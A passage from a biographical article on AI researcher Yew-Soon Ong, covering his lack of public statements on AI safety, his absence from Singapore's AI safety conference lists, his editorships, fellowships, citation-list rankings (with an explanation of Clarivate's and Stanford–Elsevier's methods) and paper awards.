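Ong did not raise any risks of AI when NTU asked whether this was the most exciting time in human history. His colleague Erik Cambria, answering the same question, warned that badly engineered AI could turn out "as bad as plastic", an invention that once looked amazing and now threatens the environment. But the question invited enthusiasm, the occasion was an award, and nobody asked Ong about safety, so it would be unfair to read much into his omission.

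Yew-Soon Ong began volunteering on the technology committee of the Association for People with Special Needs (APSN) in 2019 and later joined the board of its education arm, according to APSN. Luke Ong moderated the December 2024 panel on AI in education, where the speakers discussed opportunities and challenges. NTU does not quote anything Yew-Soon Ong said there.

Ong has come closer to discussing safety in his academic writing. In *AIR5*, a short article from 2019, he and Abhishek Gupta named five priorities for AI research: rationalizability, resilience, reproducibility, realism and responsibility. Resilience became one of CFAR's research areas three years later. But Ong does not appear to have taken a public position on how governments should regulate AI or whether people could lose control of advanced systems, at least in English-language interviews or statements.

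His name is also missing from the main documents of Singapore's AI safety conferences. SCAI's *Our brain trust of AI Experts* lists 42 experts at the first Singapore Conference on AI, none of them under an NTU or A*STAR title, so his absence is unremarkable.

The next two meetings are more informative because both institutions took part. The first, on 26 April 2025, drew more than 100 participants from 11 countries and led to the 2025 *Singapore Consensus*. Song and colleagues list Cheston Tan of A*STAR among the contributors and Luke Ong on the planning committee, but not Yew-Soon Ong. The second took place from 17 to 19 May 2026, according to *International Scientific Exchange 2026* by IMDA, the government body that regulates Singapore's media and digital industries. Bengio and colleagues name more than 100 contributors to the resulting report, but again not Yew-Soon Ong. Luke Ong was on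 the steering committee, and one contributor, Tan Yong Khiam, gave both NTU and A*STAR as his affiliation.

This does not prove that he stayed away, because the 2025 list of contributors does not include everyone who attended. It omits CFAR's Joey Zhou, whom SCAI (2025) names as a participant. But neither document is evidence of Ong's views. Anyone searching them for "Ong" will find Luke Ong, or Ong Chen Hui, who works for IMDA.

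### The end of the office in 2026

Ong's term as Chief AI Scientist ended in 2026, but A*STAR does not give an exact date. The agency still called him "Chief Artificial Intelligence (AI) Scientist and Advisor" in its announcement for the January conference. It does not appear to have announced his departure, a reason for it or a successor. CFAR reported no change in his position in its news items for the year.

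He remains at A*STAR as Distinguished AI Fellow, a title the agency has not defined publicly. A*STAR also holds a yearly competition for Fellowships and Distinguished Fellowships, which A*STAR Research's *Driving science to new horizons* describes as awards for scientific excellence and leadership within the agency. Ong's title may belong to that scheme, but the similar name does not prove it. It is also unclear whether the new position carries any duties.

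On 1 July 2026, A*STAR merged the Institute for Infocomm Research and the Institute of High Performance Computing into the Institute of Advanced Intelligence and Computing. The new institute covers AI, data, simulation, quantum computing and high-performance computing, and A*STAR expects it to make turning research into applications for industry and government easier. The two institutes' existing projects continue under the new name. According to A*STAR, CFAR is now one of the new institute's centres, and Tsang is CFAR's research director. A*STAR did not mention Ong in the merger announcement and has not linked the merger to the end of his term.

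## Editorships, IEEE Fellowship and citation lists

Apart from his posts at NTU and A*STAR, most of Ong's honours came from outside organisations, mainly the IEEE (the international professional association for electrical engineering and computing) and its Computational Intelligence Society.

### Editorships

The editor-in-chief of an academic journal has the final say on what it publishes and usually recruits the other editors. Each associate editor handles a share of the submissions, finding expert reviewers, weighing their reports and recommending whether to accept each paper. A guest editor does this for a single special issue, and the editor of a book series helps the publisher choose titles.

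In 2017 Ong became the founding editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Emerging Topics in Computational Intelligence*. His CV still gives the post as "2017-Present", but he handed over between May 2021, when IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2021) named him as editor, and November 2023, when IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2023) named Yiu-ming Cheung of Hong Kong Baptist University.

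The Computational Intelligence Society runs the journal and seems to choose its editors. Keller (2017), in *New Editor-in-Chief of the IEEE Transactions on Games*, announced a similar appointment on the society's behalf. Such an appointment shows that senior people in the field trust the editor's judgement and expect them to do a lot of largely unpaid work. It is weaker evidence of the quality of the editor's own research.

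Ong was also the first technical editor-in-chief of *Memetic Computing*, a Springer journal closer to his own subject. According to NTU's *Professional Activities*, he was founding chair of the society's task force on memetic computing and co-edited special issues on the subject for three other journals between 2007 and 2010. He has also been chief editor of Springer's book series Adaptation, Learning, and Optimization since 2008 and of a companion series for conference proceedings since 2014.

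His other journal posts are more typical of a senior academic. He is a former senior editor of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* and an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation* and *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*. Among the associate editorships with published dates, the longest was at *Soft Computing*, from 2006 to 2017. AI researchers also publish much of their work at conferences, where area chairs do roughly what associate editors do at journals. NTU reports that Ong has been an area chair or senior area chair at several of the largest conferences.

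### Fellowships

Fellow is the IEEE's highest membership grade. Colleagues nominate a candidate, a committee from one of the IEEE's specialist societies evaluates the nomination, and the board of directors makes the award. The board can elevate no more than 0.1% of voting members in a year. It elevated 296 people in 2018, according to IEEE (2018).

Ong was one of the 296 people listed in IEEE's *2018 Newly Elevated Fellows* (2018), where his citation reads "for contributions to memetic computation and applications". A*STAR calls this work "seminal", a word the citation does not use. IEEE elevated him for this work a year before he became A*STAR's chief AI scientist.

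He later joined the Computational Intelligence Society's Fellow evaluation committee. According to the list of his professional activities, he became a member in 2023 and chair in 2024, with a term running to 2026. His homepage lists him as chair for 2023–2025, perhaps because it counts his year as an ordinary member.

In 2024 Ong also became a Fellow of the Academy of Engineering, Singapore, a much smaller body. It had 104 fellows in early 2019, 11 of them elected the year before, according to SAEng (2019). Not all are researchers; the 2018 group included the chief executive of the defence and engineering company ST Engineering and the head of ExxonMobil's Asia Pacific business. Election therefore reflects a person's standing in Singapore's engineering profession as a whole. Ong's profiles give the year of his election but no citation, so it is unclear which part of his career the academy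 was recognising.

### Highly Cited Researchers

No committee of peers nominates people for Highly Cited Researchers, a yearly list by the data company Clarivate. The company's analysts start from citation counts:

1. They collect "highly cited papers", which rank in the top 1% by citations for their field and year of publication. The 2025 list used papers from 2014 to 2024.
2. They sort the papers into 21 broad fields, mostly by journal.
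3. They set the number of places in each field using the square root of the number of authors on its highly cited papers.
4. They pick the researchers with enough highly cited papers and citations, then remove some after further checks.

The square root, which Clarivate explains in its *Executive Summary Highly Cited Researchers 2021* (2021), favours small fields. A field with 10,000 authors would get about 100 places, while one with 40,000 would get only about 200. Klein and Kranke, who have studied the list, say Clarivate introduced this step to allow for the fields' different sizes.

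For computer scientists, which papers are counted matters as much as the formula. Clarivate's *Evaluation and selection* (2025) limits the count to articles and reviews in indexed journals, so Ong's papers at conferences such as ICML and NeurIPS should not count towards his listing, however often other researchers cite them.

**Cross-Field** is a separate category for people who have highly cited papers in several fields but not enough in any one of them. To compare such people, the analysts adjust for each field's threshold, according to HKU's *Evolving Benchmarks*, a University of Hong Kong blog post. Each paper counts as a fraction of the number its field requires, and the fractions have to add up to at least 1. Suppose computer science required 10 papers and engineering 8. A researcher with 6 in computer science and 4 in engineering would miss both thresholds but would score

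6/10 + 4/8 = 1.1

and so have enough papers for Cross-Field. These thresholds are invented, because Clarivate keeps the real ones secret.

Cross-Field is by far the largest category, with 3,251 of the 7,090 awards in Clarivate's *2026 Analysis* (2026), compared with 118 for computer science. Because the journal mostly determines a paper's field, a computer scientist who also publishes in engineering journals can have papers in two fields without changing subject.

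Ong was on the list in 2015, 2016 and 2025. Thomson Reuters produced it until Clarivate took over the business. His CV has two entries for 2016, under "Thomson Reuters" and "Web of Science" (the citation database behind the list), which probably refer to the same listing.

A*STAR reports that his 2025 listing was in Cross-Field, so he qualified that year only by combining several fields. He must have qualified within a single field in 2015 and 2016, because Clarivate did not introduce the Cross-Field category until its *2018 HCR Report* (2018). The lists cover different years, the thresholds change, and the checks are now much stricter, so the change of category doesn't mean that his influence shrank.

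The gap between 2016 and 2025 is also hard to interpret. Clarivate draws up a new list every year, and its *Highly Cited Researchers* (2026) warns that a listing one year does not guarantee one the next. Ong's homepage does not mention the 2026 list, which came out on 18 November, but the page may predate it.

### Other citation lists

Ong's profiles also place him among the "World's Most Influential Scientific Minds", which his CV dates to 2015. This was the title of the report that Thomson Reuters published with its highly cited list, not a separate prize. Universities still use the phrase for Clarivate's version of the list. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2025) applied it to nine chemical engineers because they were on that year's list. Ong's two 2015 entries are therefore best counted as one.

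The Stanford–Elsevier list of the "World's Top 2% Scientists" is a separate exercise. John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues compile it from Scopus, a citation database owned by the publisher Elsevier. They score each scientist on six measures:

- total citations
- the h-index, which is the largest number h for which the scientist has h papers with at least h citations each
- a version of the h-index that allows for the number of co-authors
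- citations to papers the scientist wrote alone
- citations to papers the scientist wrote alone or as first author
- citations to papers the scientist wrote alone, or as first or last author.

Each measure x becomes a number between 0 and 1:

score = ln(1 + x) / ln(1 + x_max)

where x_max is the highest value any scientist has. The total is the sum of the six scores. The logarithm keeps a few enormous counts from dominating. If the most cited scientist had 999,999 citations, someone with 9,999 would have only 1% as many but would still score 0.67 on that measure.

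The list includes the 100,000 scientists with the highest totals and anyone else in the top 2% of their subfield. It has separate editions for whole careers and for single years. Ong's homepage says he has been on it every year from 2020 to 2025 but does not say which edition.

| | Highly Cited Researchers | Stanford–Elsevier list |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Papers in the top 1% of their field and year | Citations to all of a scientist's papers |
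| Period | The last 11 years | A whole career or a single year |
| Position among the authors | Not part of the published criteria | Three of the six measures depend on it |
| Size | 6,868 people in 2025 | More than 200,000 people |

A scientist with many moderately cited papers could therefore rank well on the Stanford–Elsevier list and never appear on Clarivate's. Ong's years on both lists suggest that he has many cited papers, including some cited unusually often. Neither list measures whether the work is correct or useful, or how much he contributed to joint papers.

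### Criticisms and safeguards

The main criticism of such lists is that researchers can inflate their citations by citing themselves, arranging for colleagues to cite them, or putting their names on an implausible number of papers. The rewards for being listed add to the temptation. Clarivate acknowledges that the rewards are high in some countries, and that institutions sometimes offer fellowships to listed researchers who work elsewhere.

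Clarivate now screens for extreme self-citation and for researchers who get more than half their citations from co-authors. It also leaves out retracted papers and papers with more than 30 authors, and bars anyone whom an institution, funder, publisher or government agency has formally found guilty of misconduct. It looks for researchers who rely unusually heavily on reviews, because reviews attract four or five times as many citations as ordinary articles on average. It dropped mathematics in 2023 and 2024 because the field has so few citations that a small group of colleagues can distort the results. It brought mathematics back in 2025 with extra screening.

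Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* reports that exclusions from the list over integrity concerns rose from 500 in 2022 to 2,400 in 2025, or about one for every three people who made the list. Of the 2,400, Clarivate excluded 432 for publishing too many papers. Times Higher Education's *‘Hyperprolific authors’ omitted from highly cited researcher list* (2025) reports that most of them were based in China. Clarivate says it treats their output as abnormal but is not accusing them of misconduct. Ong made the 2025 list, so he passed that year's checks.

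Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Clarivate keeps its thresholds secret to discourage gaming, but this also stops outsiders from reproducing its results. It admits that the list is "very male-heavy", which it attributes to bias in academic publishing, and that another formula would produce different names. The Stanford–Elsevier list is more open. Its formula is public, and it includes results with and without self-citations and now shows how many of a scientist's papers have been retracted.

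### Paper awards

A paper award is easier to interpret than a citation list because it recognizes a specific paper. Ong reports six paper awards from IEEE journals and magazines on his homepage, but his older CV gives different years for some of them. The table matches the awards to papers where possible. TEVC stands for *IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation*.

| Award year | Publication | Winning paper | Paper's year |
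|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 or 2013 | TEVC | Probably *A Probabilistic Memetic Framework* | 2009 |
| 2015 | *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine* | *A Unified Framework for Symbiosis of Evolutionary Mechanisms* | 2012 |
| 2019 | TEVC | *Multifactorial Evolution* | 2016 |
| 2023 | TEVC | *Multifactorial Evolutionary Algorithm with Online Transfer Parameter Estimation* | 2020 |
| 2025 | TEVC | Unidentified | Probably 2022 |
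| 2027 | *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence* | Unidentified, on physics-informed machine learning | Probably 2024 |

The IEEE Computational Intelligence Society usually gives these awards three years after a paper is published, when it can see how other researchers have responded to it. One of its certificates, the *Outstanding Paper Award for 2022* (2025), gives both years. The publication dates in the last two rows are estimated from this pattern.

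It also helps date the earliest award, which the homepage puts in 2013 and the CV in 2012. The CV links the award to Nguyen Quang Huy, who wrote the 2009 paper with Ong and Meng Hiot Lim. If that paper won, 2012 is more likely.

The CV also lists a TEVC award in 2015 and none in 2019, which is almost certainly a mistake. IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine (2015) lists Ong's award that year as the magazine's own, for a paper with Minh Nghia Le, Yaochu Jin and Bernhard Sendhoff. The TEVC award went to a different paper. NTU's *IEEE TEVC Outstanding Paper Award* (2018) documents the 2019 award.

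That announcement dates from September 2018, months before the award year began. Similarly, A*STAR published *2023 IEEE Transactions on Evolutionary Computation Outstanding Paper Award* (2022) in August 2022. Early announcements would explain why Ong's homepage already lists an award for 2027.

The 2019 and 2023 awards went to the papers that introduced the multitasking algorithms MFEA and MFEA-II. The awards are good evidence that specialists in evolutionary computation value this work. They are weaker evidence of its standing in AI as a whole, because the society that chose the winners specialises in this kind of research.

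### State honours and teaching awards

Singapore awarded Ong the Public Administration Medal (Silver) in 2019 for his contributions to education and his service to NTU. He received the Long Service Medal in 2025.

NTU gave Ong teaching awards at school level in 2008, college level in 2015 and university level in 2016. He was also a "Most Popular Lecturer" in 2009. In 2023 he received an award from the Global MOOC and Online Education Alliance, which promotes online university courses.
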